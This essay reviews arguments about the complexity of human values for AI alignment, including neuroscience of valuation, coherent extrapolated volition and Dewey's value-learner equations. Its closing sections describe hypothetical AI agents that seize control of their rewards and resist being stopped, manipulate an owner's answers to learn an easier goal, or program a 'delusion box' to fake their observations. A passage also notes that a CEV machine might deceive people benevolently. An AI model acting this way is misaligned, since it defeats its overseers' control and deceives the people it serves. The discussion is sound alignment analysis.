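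Newer experiments have not settled whether disgust affects moral judgement. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. In their first study, the people with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, so any effect may be due to discomfort in general. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 students make moral judgements in three sessions, with a smell of strawberries, a smell of fish, or plain water. The students condemned harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely with the fish than with the strawberries, but the smell made no difference to their judgements of impure acts, such as drinking urine. One popular theory of disgust predicts the reverse, as some earlier experiments had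 found. According to *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), it was still unclear whether such effects replicate at all.

The failure of this research also weakens another claim in the chapter, that rule-based moral thinking may mostly be a rationalisation of emotional reactions. Muehlhauser and Helm cited the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene for this view. According to May, Greene regarded the disgust experiments as especially direct evidence for the influence of emotion. Landy and Goodwin acknowledge that emotions may still shape moral judgement in other ways, but these experiments now provide little evidence of that influence.

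This helps anyone who wants a machine to learn what people value, because moral judgements that a smell in the room could reverse would be poor evidence of those values. Even taken at face value, though, the original results would have shown only that moral judgements are an unreliable measure of people's values, which does not make the values themselves more complex.

### How brains put a value on things

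Muehlhauser and Helm considered whether people might have simple values but be unable to report them, and thought neuroscience had ruled this out.

They first pointed back to hedonic hotspots, small brain regions thought to add pleasure to a sensation. Some lie in the ventral pallidum, deep in the front half of the brain. Researchers have studied them mostly in rats, by watching their facial responses to sweet tastes, so it is uncertain how much they explain about a person's enjoyment of a friendship or a proof.

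The hotspots are evidence both for and against complexity. If the same process makes very different sensations pleasant, pleasures have something simple in common. But the chapter attributes pleasure to the hotspots and desire to a different system, which relies on dopamine. If the two systems are separate, a person can want something without enjoying it, and a designer who wanted to maximise a single quantity would have to choose between desire and pleasure. That gives only two candidates for what people value, far fewer than Frankena's eighteen groups of goods.

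According to the chapter, economists had long assumed that people behave as if they calculate the expected value of each option, without claiming that the brain performs this calculation. Neuroscientists later found neurons in primates that fire faster when an available action has a higher expected value. In some situations the brain chooses the action with the highest value, and in others it chooses the first action whose value reaches a threshold.

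Neurons fire somewhat irregularly, which can make people's values seem inconsistent when they aren't. Suppose a person values an apple at 10 and a pear at 9, and random variation in firing usually adds or subtracts a point or two. The person will mostly take the apple but will sometimes take the pear. An observer might conclude that the person's preferences keep changing, although the underlying values are constant and can be written as two numbers.

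The chapter also reports that the brain usually encodes value relative to a reference point, and that the reference point moves. It gives two examples with quite different implications. In the first, the reference point depends on what a person is looking at. If the brain signal represents the value of the item in view minus the value of the other item, then for the apple and the pear it will be +1 while the person looks at the apple and −1 while the person looks at the pear. The sign changes when the person looks from one to the other, but the apple is better by one in both cases.

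The second example is ownership. A person who owns a mug might refuse to sell it for less than seven dollars but, without the mug, refuse to pay more than three. At five dollars, this person would keep a mug they own but not buy one they lack. The preference itself depends on the starting point, so there is no single answer for a designer who wants to know what the mug is worth to this person.

### The two-step task

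Muehlhauser and Helm put most weight on evidence that the brain values actions in two ways. Model-free valuation depends on how much reward an action has brought before, and produces something like habits. Model-based valuation uses knowledge of how the world works to predict an action's results. Their main source on how the two work in people is an experiment that Daw, Gershman and colleagues reported in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011).

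Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of a game. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols, and the choice led to one of two coloured screens. For example, the left symbol might lead to a green screen 70 percent of the time and a yellow screen otherwise, while the right symbol did the opposite. There the player chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

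The most informative rounds are the ones where something unusual happens. A player picks the left symbol, gets the yellow screen against the odds, chooses an option there and wins. A player who relies on model-free valuation has learned that picking left paid off, and will tend to pick left again. A player who relies on model-based valuation has learned that the yellow screen is a good place to be. The right symbol usually leads there, so this player will tend to switch. The two ways of valuing make different predictions only after an unusual screen:

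| What happened in the last round | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, money | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no money | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, money | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no money | Switch | Repeat |

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) gives the equations that researchers generally use for this game. The model-free rule compares what the player received with what the player expected, and moves the old value part of the way towards the new result:

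new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, a win counts as 1, and the first choice gets full credit for it. After the lucky round on the yellow screen, the model-free value of the left symbol rises to 0.75, while the right symbol stays at 0.5. The model-based calculation raises the value of the winning option on the yellow screen to 0.75 and works backwards. This makes the left symbol worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and the right symbol worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

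Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of valuation. A win made players more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free rule predicts. The size of this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, which only the model-based calculation predicts. A model that mixed the two explained the choices better than either alone. For the median player, model-free values had a weight of 61 percent and model-based values 39 percent. With those weights, the player in the example would value the left symbol at about 0.68 and the right at 0.57, and would probably pick left again.

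The model-free pattern was reliable in 14 of the 17 players and the model-based pattern in 10, but only 7 clearly showed both.

The researchers also scanned the players' brains. They looked mainly at the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists associated with model-free learning, and expected the structure of the game not to affect its activity. Instead, the activity reflected both kinds of valuation, in proportions that matched each player's choices. Daw and colleagues concluded that this challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner and suggests a more integrated system. Muehlhauser and Helm cited the paper when they wrote that different learning algorithms adjust the two processes, but did not mention this conclusion.

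Later work has made the division less certain. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022), the original game gave players no real incentive to use model-based valuation, so they may have planned less than they would if planning increased their rewards. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers whether apparently model-free players are repeating a learned sequence of actions as a single unit. *Active inference and the two-step task* (2022) applies to the same game a model in which people act partly to reduce their uncertainty.

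The most serious challenge came from Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). When they explained the game more thoroughly, players made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. They also showed that a player who plans carefully but misunderstands the rules can appear to use a mixture of the two systems. Habits certainly exist, but the 61 percent figure may partly reflect how confusing the original instructions were, and it is not a good estimate of how much of human choice is habit.

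### One scale for different goods

The chapter's account of choice implies that the brain values actions on a common scale, since it has to compare their values to pick the best one. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm added that the brain records how much better one thing is than another, not just which is better.

Other research supports the idea of a common scale. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons responded to the value of the juice the monkey chose, regardless of which juice it was. Daw and colleagues note that many studies in humans have found that activity in the striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises and falls with the value people expect.

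If the brain can turn an apple and a newspaper into two numbers and pick the larger, its method of comparing goods is simple, however different the goods are. The chapter does not discuss this evidence of simplicity. The evidence also counts against the view that people cannot compare different goods at all, but it does not contradict value pluralism, since two goods can be comparable without one being a form of the other.

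A common scale makes value only a little simpler, however. A supermarket till puts everything on one scale, but its price list may have thirty thousand lines. A common scale supplies only the weights for trading one good against another, so the goods themselves must still be defined. A neuron's faster firing for a preferred juice is therefore no evidence of how long a definition of justice would have to be.

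### From complicated brains to complicated values

Muehlhauser and Helm inferred that human values are complex from the fact that the brain's system for making choices is complicated. This doesn't follow, because a complicated system can have a simple goal. Deep Blue had hundreds of specialised chips and elaborate rules for evaluating positions, but its goal was simply to win at chess. The brain's two valuation systems, moving reference point and irregular neurons could likewise all serve one simple desire.

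The two-step task is an especially clear example because its only prize was money. Model-free and model-based valuation are two ways of finding out which symbol leads to that prize, so players were pursuing the same thing whichever one they used. An experiment with a single prize cannot show how many things people value, however complicated their strategies for winning it are.

The most relevant finding the chapter reports is that the brain may work out an item's value by adding up values for many of its properties. Someone choosing a snack might consider its taste, price and healthiness. This list of properties resembles a list of goods, but not everything on it is an intrinsic good. Most people care about a low price only because they could spend the money on something else. To support the complexity claim, researchers would have to show that many properties still influence people's choices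 when people know those properties lead to nothing further.

The evidence that values are partly hidden is fairly good. People often cannot tell the true reason for a choice from one they have just made up. This is a strong argument against basing a powerful machine's goal on what people say about themselves, but a weak argument that values are complex, because a simple desire can be hidden too. A man who does everything for status may sincerely believe he has a dozen nobler motives, so his description of his values would be much longer than the correct one.

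There is also good evidence that people's choices are inconsistent, although it comes mainly from older research that the chapter cites elsewhere. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme to others as letting 400 people die, only 22 percent preferred it, so no single ranking of the outcomes fits both answers.

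This kind of inconsistency can have simple causes. Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with a short theory in which people treat gains and losses differently. The difficulty for a designer is deciding which conflicting choices express what people value and which are mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to settle this by reading a utility function from the model-based system alone.

These studies provide very little evidence for or against the complexity of value. Most examined one kind of choice at a time, such as which face is more attractive or which symbol pays. A proper test would have people choose between many kinds of goods, including ones that matter greatly to them, and measure how many separate terms a model needs before adding more stops improving its predictions. A small number would give hedonists and others who believe in a simple good their first real support from neuroscience,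 while a number that kept growing would suggest that Frankena's list is too short.

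## The proposal to extrapolate human values

Both main texts propose that a machine learn its starting values from people and then work out how those values would change if people reflected on them. In the abstract of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories, which are based on what people would want under better conditions instead of what they want now. Nobody has counted how many separate things people value, and neither text proposes to wait for a count or to write a full list by hand.

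### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with people who already distinguish what they want from what they would like to want. In their examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others.

Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is one way to extrapolate values. A person compares particular judgements with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. Muehlhauser and Helm apply this to desires and policies about desires, neither of which automatically takes priority. Mary might adopt a policy of wanting only healthy food, notice that it rules out cake at her daughter's wedding, and relax it.

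Full-information theories judge desires by what a person would want if they were better informed. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would not want it if they knew what it was. Richard Brandt (1979) proposed testing desires by asking which would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

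These theories must specify whose wants count. Someone going to the cinema has good reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of that person would already know them and have no wish to look. Peter Railton (1986) avoided this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual, ignorant self to want. Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal advisor theories.

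### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) made a similar idea into a goal for a machine. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is B, since he would have asked for B if he had known. To extrapolate someone's volition, a machine would use a detailed model of that person's mind to work out what a changed version of the person would choose.

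Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, does this for the whole of humanity and makes four changes to each person. People know more, as with the boxes. They also think faster or better, so someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana sees the simple one. They are more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though Fred claims to be protecting others and doesn't consider hatred a reason to kill. The machine would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Finally, people have grown up further together, since they form many of their values around others and would turn out differently if they reflected alone.

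The machine acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Wishes are weighed by strength and clarity as well as by numbers, so a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a faint, confused one of 60 percent. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust a result. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as with someone who would not want a banana if they got one and would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. All three should weaken an instruction to act much more than a warning against acting. If there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the machine should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

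In theory, CEV is much safer than the Golem Genie because a young AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down when the results are too chaotic, instead of guessing. But this helps only when the procedure can detect that it is failing, and Yudkowsky did not specify the procedure. He called it "something complicated" and described his three measures as ad hoc. He expected the document to be out of date within weeks, then added that this had happened in two days. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought he had confused the procedure that a first AI would run with a description of a good world to live in.

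A second paper titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010), cited in Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper, recommended the approach to machine ethicists as a way to avoid programming in any particular moral theory. Yudkowsky explained what a programmer needs from it in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a later post that compares CEV with moral philosophy. He argued that telling a chess program to make wise, well-informed moves is useless, but that programmers can use a definition of a good move as one that leads to a position the program can recognise as a win, because they can approximate it even if no computer can search that far. He thought that "add true beliefs to a model of the person and run it for longer" sounded like a definition of that kind. Extrapolating values also helps with Frankena's list, since a machine that learns its values by studying people does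 not rely on programmers to remember every item.

### Simpler after reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm claim six advantages for extrapolation. Two are that a machine could act on people's considered wishes instead of their momentary ones, and that moral progress would not stop when programmers fixed the machine's goal. The second is a good answer to the problem of the genie that never accepts new instructions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead told it to do what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments, they would have left room for a better answer.

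The other four advantages are hopes about the result of reflection, which may remove contradictions within each person, make values simpler, bring different people's values closer together, and so produce something suitable as a machine's goal. To illustrate convergence, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. The example assumes atheism, and it shows only that both men would give up a wish, after which they might still want quite different things.

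The hope for simpler values is also awkward in a chapter that argues at length that values are complex. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since people's present values could be complex even if reflection would simplify them. But if reflection does simplify values, a short goal might turn out to be right, as Wei Dai had suspected, and the chapter's evidence for complexity would only be a reason not to choose a goal too early. Designers would still have to deal with complexity, because the machine would need an accurate model of people's complicated present values before it could simplify them.

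Both main texts recommend extrapolating human values, but they differ on what should survive the process. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to study people so that no value would be left out. Muehlhauser and Helm looked forward to losing some values, such as a demand for ice cream that natural selection and culture had produced. But Yudkowsky thought the love of novelty was also an accident of evolution, and its loss was one of his main examples of a ruined future. An extrapolation would therefore have to separate the accidents people would gladly lose from the ones they would insist on keeping. Muehlhauser and Helm left this to each person's own reflection, a process nobody had specified.

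### A hidden utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm offered one concrete research idea. Economists who try to work out a utility function from people's choices run into inconsistencies, such as preferences that reverse when the wording changes. The proposal is to find the source of the inconsistency in the brain:

1. Several valuation systems contribute to each choice, and they sometimes disagree.
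2. The model-based system, which predicts the results of actions, may be more consistent than the choices people actually make. It may also be the only system whose verdicts people would endorse if they understood their own brains.
3. Neuroscientists learn to predict when other systems overrule it, especially the model-free system, which repeats whatever worked before.
4. Researchers correct for those choices and recover a utility function from what remains.

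The person would then have a "hidden" utility function without consistently acting on it, and extrapolation could start from there.

Muehlhauser and Helm contrasted their approach with a method that Nielsen and Jensen published in 2004, which they described as the first computationally tractable way to learn a utility function from inconsistent behaviour. Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. Suppose someone has cake at 63 lunches out of 100 and salad at the other 37. If the departures are random, the more frequent choice is the better evidence, and this person prefers cake. But suppose that 70 of the lunches were hurried and habitual, and that the person had cake at 60 of those but salad at 27 of the 30 unhurried ones. On Muehlhauser and Helm's approach, the unhurried lunches are the better evidence, and the person prefers salad.

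This is an improvement in principle, because systematic mistakes do not cancel out, however many choices researchers collect. But it does not deal well with the chapter's own example of inconsistency. The people who chose between programmes to fight a disease had probably never faced such a problem, so the reversal more likely arose during deliberation than from habit. Model-based valuation is also a poor guide to what people endorse. An addict may plan carefully how to get the next dose, and a kind person may be glad that kindness has become a habit. The later work on the two-step task also makes it doubtful that researchers can cleanly separate the two systems.

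Nobody seems to have carried out the plan. The closest work uses assumptions about typical mistakes instead of brain data. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described a way to infer people's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, the method can infer that the person may prefer the café.

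### Sobel's objections

Muehlhauser and Helm listed many open questions, including which extrapolation procedure to use, whose values to put into it, how far those values would converge, whether a computer could run the procedure without doing unacceptable harm, and how resilient our values are to imperfect extrapolation. The last question is the fragility problem again. If leaving one item off a list of values can ruin the future, a mistake in the procedure might do so too, and the chapter gives no reason to expect the procedure to tolerate errors any better.

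In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to full-information theories. Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posted as crazy88, considered whether these objections also apply to extrapolating one person's values. Sobel's first objection is that a person has too many informed selves. The informed version of you at thirty may disagree with the one at sixty, and it is unclear which should advise you.

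Sobel's next two objections start from the idea that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another. An adviser would therefore have to live every possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then remember them all. Sobel argued that remembering a life may be too different from living it for the adviser to judge it fairly, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. His fourth objection is that an adviser accustomed to perfection might think we would be better off dead, just as we might think we would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage.

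Muehlhauser and Williamson replied that the philosophers Sobel criticized were trying to define what is good for a person and so needed a plausible answer in every case, while a machine only has to find out what is good accurately enough to produce a decent world. They suggested simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a parliament, an idea taken from Bostrom. This would combine the voices without requiring amnesia. However, they admitted that no member would have lived all the lives being compared, that a badly chosen parliament might be full of mad people, and that the fourth objection probably still applied.

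In the comments, Yudkowsky denied that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he did not want that opinion to count. The heroin example is convincing, but it means someone has to decide which experiences inform a person and which corrupt them. On the fourth objection, he argued that the adviser would look down on our lives only because people judge gains and losses relative to what they are used to. Any procedure that made a person's preferences consistent would have to remove that habit anyway. Another commenter thought an adviser at such a high level would recommend raising us to it, not killing us.

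A parliament also needs a rule for when its members cannot agree. In Bostrom's original version, each member then has a random chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of this version in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose the members represent humanity, and 1 percent of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, the expected value of a breakdown in negotiations is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

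Replacing the fallback rule would fix that fault, but conflicting views would still need to be combined. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) examined the same problem for theories on which moral facts depend on the preferences of a community of idealised advisers, who may still rank the options differently. In 2024, *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad) was still proposing ways to develop and test a parliamentary approach.

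### Sotala's definition of human values

The Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala, who worked with the institute, thought the machine's designers first needed a better definition of human values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), he complained that neither CEV, nor Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal, nor simpler ones that infer goals from behaviour had satisfactorily defined what the machine was supposed to learn.

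He argued that preferences were not enough. In one experiment, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand that they will then get only two. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Preferences also leave out the reasons behind them, which people need when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no height limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the Supreme Court limited this right, presumably because landowners lost little and everyone gained air travel. A machine that knew only the old preference could not have worked out that the right should be limited.

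Sotala defined values as concepts that sum up situations in which a person has received rewards and which the person therefore comes to value for their own sake. He thought the brain might record these values partly as affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept. For example, someone attacked in a particular street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there. A machine could first identify what rewards a person, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It could then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible futures.

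This definition explains where complexity might come from better than the chapter does. Almost any concept can become a value, so a full description of one person's values might be very long, even if a few kinds of reward and a learning rule produced them all. The definition also creates a difficulty for CEV. Sotala suspected that when people resolve a moral dilemma, the losing intuitions may weaken, which could affect how they resolve the next one. The final values would then depend on the order of the dilemmas, and there would be no single set for a machine to discover.

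Sotala suggested that a machine might then nudge people towards whichever values were easiest to satisfy. This comes close to the failure that Muehlhauser and Helm found in desire satisfaction, where the machine rewires the slower runner to want second place, but Sotala would allow it only if the person approved under their existing values. He acknowledged that his framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that he had not worked out how it applied if the brain has several learning systems. His definition therefore could not yet help anyone looking for a hidden utility function.

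### Extrapolation in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's Arbital article on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) no longer recommends it for a first AI. He thinks the first AI should perform limited tasks, and that a project might agree in advance to attempt CEV with its second. He also expects people's extrapolated wishes to agree on only some things. Almost everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, and the AI should leave such choices alone.

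Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues in detail that people would continue to disagree about much more than tastes in food. People now agree about goods such as health largely because health helps with almost any aim. As technology lets them pursue their aims more precisely, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences will want increasingly different lives. Even if both became classical utilitarians, they could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

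The argument is strongest if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are, people might come to agree on them and still not want to act on them. In either case, the argument weakens Muehlhauser and Helm's hope that values will converge. CEV could still forbid disasters that nearly everyone would reject, but it would give little guidance about what to build. Forethought's researchers put more hope in trade. For example, one group might fill the Milky Way with a common-sense utopia while utilitarians used the other galaxies.

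Other recent authors reject the idea that there is a final set of values to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the CEV framing not very useful. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises the assumption that an idealised state reflects human values more accurately than the messy preferences people express. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor but aims to help people flourish throughout the development and use of AI, without assuming a coherent endpoint.

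Parts of the older programme survive. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes that language models could support a computational version of reflective equilibrium, but warns about consensus that alignment itself induces. Sotala's complaint also remains relevant. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers still use preferences as a substitute for values, and their training methods treat those preferences as if they were uniform and unchanging.

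*Position* (2026) keeps the idea of an idealised target but avoids extrapolating what humanity would want. It argues that almost any set of goals depends on accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, so it requires these and leaves room for different values beyond them. It points out that a machine following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some benevolent deception, whereas its own proposal would require the machine to tell the truth.

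## What was put into mathematics and what stayed in prose

Nobody has written the extrapolation procedure as a program, and most of the argument leading up to it is also in ordinary language. Neither Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter nor Yudkowsky's conference paper, in the volume edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues, contains equations. The only code in Yudkowsky's paper is the student's broken grocery program. Both texts use mathematical terms such as "utility function", so a reader could easily assume that a proof supports them. Some related work was mathematical, much of it in the same conference volume, but it concerned other questions.

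### What neither text defined

LessWrong's contributors state that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that captures them is long, but they give no figure. Neither printed text uses this measure, and Muehlhauser and Helm never define "complex".

It would have been hard to put a figure on the complexity of human values. An upper limit is easy in principle, because it is the length of any program that specifies them. A lower limit requires a proof that no shorter program does so, and in the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that a given consistent set of axioms can prove such limits only up to a fixed size. That size is modest for the axioms mathematicians ordinarily use, so nobody could prove from them that human values need a billion bits, even if they do. The claim that human values are complex therefore had to rest on examples and plausibility, which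 is acceptable as long as the claim is not treated as a theorem.

Neither text defines a valuable future. Yudkowsky writes of a "positive outcome", and Muehlhauser and Helm of a universe we want. These phrases are enough for examples in which everyone recoils from the result, but a claim about how much value a future loses needs a scale and a baseline. Yudkowsky worded his version carefully, saying that a utility function that is 90 percent complete or accurate "may not" produce 90 percent of the utility. To prove anything stronger, he would have had to explain how to measure completeness.

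There is also no theorem that a simple goal leads to a worthless future. The "folk theorem" that Yudkowsky mentions is a different claim, that a rational agent would ordinarily keep its present goal. Muehlhauser and Helm could not have stated a theorem about superoptimizers, because they did not define "superoptimizer" precisely. They took their informal idea of optimization power from the AI researcher Shane Legg but declined to use his formula, because it covered only reinforcement learning problems and treated the agent's computation as happening outside the physical world.

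### Dewey's three equations

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, a short paper for the same conference, put a neighbouring problem into symbols. Daniel Dewey, who thanked Yudkowsky and Salamon for their help, started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. The agent acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action, y<sub>k</sub>, and then receives an observation, x<sub>k</sub>, until its last cycle, m. In reinforcement learning, each observation includes a reward, r<sub>k</sub>, and the agent chooses its action by this rule:

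y<sub>k</sub> = argmax Σ (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) × P(yx<sub>≤m</sub> | yx<sub>&lt;k</sub> y<sub>k</sub>)

yx<sub>&lt;k</sub> stands for everything the agent has done and observed so far, and yx<sub>≤m</sub> for a complete history up to the end of its life. P is the probability of that history, given the past and the action under consideration. The agent multiplies this probability by the rewards it would receive from now on, adds up the results over all possible futures (Σ), and chooses the action with the highest total (argmax).

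Dewey objected that nothing in the rule matters except r, the reward. Such an agent serves human goals only while people have arranged the world so that serving them brings rewards. It could get more reward by breaking that arrangement, and a more intelligent agent would be better at breaking it. Once it had seized control of its rewards, it would go on acquiring energy, space and protection so that nobody could stop it. Dewey therefore thought it misleading to compare the agent to a person taking drugs, as some writers had, since a drug user is eventually satisfied and becomes less active.

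His second equation replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed utility function, U, which takes a complete history and returns a number:

y<sub>k</sub> = argmax Σ U(yx<sub>≤m</sub>) × P(yx<sub>≤m</sub> | yx<sub>&lt;k</sub> y<sub>k</sub>)

A programmer can now give the agent goals other than reward. The agent has no motive to replace its utility function U with one that is easier to satisfy, because it would use U to evaluate the change. Gandhi would likewise refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed.

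Dewey's U, however, has to infer distant events from local observations and allow for unreliable sensors. It must also distinguish between any two outcomes that people value differently, and score them in proportion to those values. Writing U as a single symbol hides all the difficulty of defining the goods on Frankena's list.

The equation can also describe the behaviour of any agent. For any agent, we can set U to 1 if every action in the history is the one that agent would have taken, and to 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this U behaves exactly like the original. Fitting the equation is therefore no evidence about whether an agent's values are simple, complicated or good.

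The third equation is for programmers who cannot write U in advance. It describes a value learner, an agent that starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and learns which is right:

y<sub>k</sub> = argmax Σ P<sub>1</sub>(yx<sub>≤m</sub> | yx<sub>&lt;k</sub> y<sub>k</sub>) × Σ<sub>U</sub> U(yx<sub>≤m</sub>) × P<sub>2</sub>(U | yx<sub>≤m</sub>)

P<sub>1</sub> is the same probability as before. P<sub>2</sub> is the probability that a candidate is right, given that whole history. The inner sum, Σ<sub>U</sub>, averages the candidates' scores, weighted by those probabilities. The programmers supply the pool and P<sub>2</sub>, so they have to decide what counts as evidence about goals.

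Suppose a household robot finds a bundle of old letters while clearing a drawer. It has two candidate utility functions, one for an owner who wants a tidy house and one for an owner who treasures keepsakes:

| Candidate | Letters thrown away | Letters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy house | 10 | 0 |
| Keepsakes | −40 | 5 |

The robot gives the first candidate an 80 percent chance of being right. It can throw the letters away now or ask the owner first, which lowers the score by one point under either candidate because it interrupts her. Throwing them away now has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. If the robot asks, there is an 80 percent chance she says to throw them out, for a score of 9, and a 20 percent chance she says to keep them, for a score of 4. Asking therefore has an expected score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.

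So the robot asks, although nobody gave it a rule about asking. If it had been 99 percent sure of the first candidate, it would have thrown the letters away without asking her, because throwing them away would have been worth 9.5 and asking 8.95. A value learner defers to people only while it is unsure enough, and how sure it becomes depends on the P<sub>2</sub> its programmers wrote.

### When the learner can choose its lesson

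The robot could also ask, "You don't want these, do you?" Suppose almost everyone says no. If, under P<sub>2</sub>, this answer proves that the owner wants a tidy house, the robot can count on 9 points, more than the 8 it expects from an honest question, so it would talk her into the goal that is easier to score on.

Dewey denied that a value learner would do this. He wrote that an agent cannot purposefully make any utility function more or less probable by its actions, as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms. He is right if P<sub>2</sub> takes the wording of the question into account, since an answer that everyone would give to that wording carries no information about the owner. But the equation also allows other choices of P<sub>2</sub>, including the naive one that ignores the wording.

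The risk that an agent would influence the values it learns became a research problem of its own. *Value loading*, a LessWrong article partly inspired by a draft of Dewey's paper, gives a similar equation and acknowledges that it is vulnerable when an agent's actions can change which values the agent will later expect to be correct. Learning values is often harmless. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who may be at work or at home. The drone learns what it should want by finding out where the customer is, which would become a problem if it could also send the customer to the nearer address. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agents have a motive to influence the values they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that has none.

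### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau also contributed to the volume edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues, with a model that describes the problem of agents tampering with their own inputs but does not solve it. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which changes nothing at first but can be programmed by the agent to alter what it observes. Ring and Orseau then considered what four kinds of agents would do once they had good reason to believe the box was there.

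An agent that seeks rewards will program the box to show it the maximum reward, which is 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r its average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least p. Ignoring it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), since the honest reward is r if the box exists and cannot exceed 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that averages 0.5 and about 91 percent for one that averages 0.9, so higher rewards for honest work delay the problem but don't remove it.

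The second agent wants to reach a goal, and the goal's value to it halves with every step of delay. If it can fake the right observations in one step but needs ten to reach the goal honestly, it will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1 in 512. A third agent, which wants to predict its observations correctly, will set the box to produce monotonous observations.

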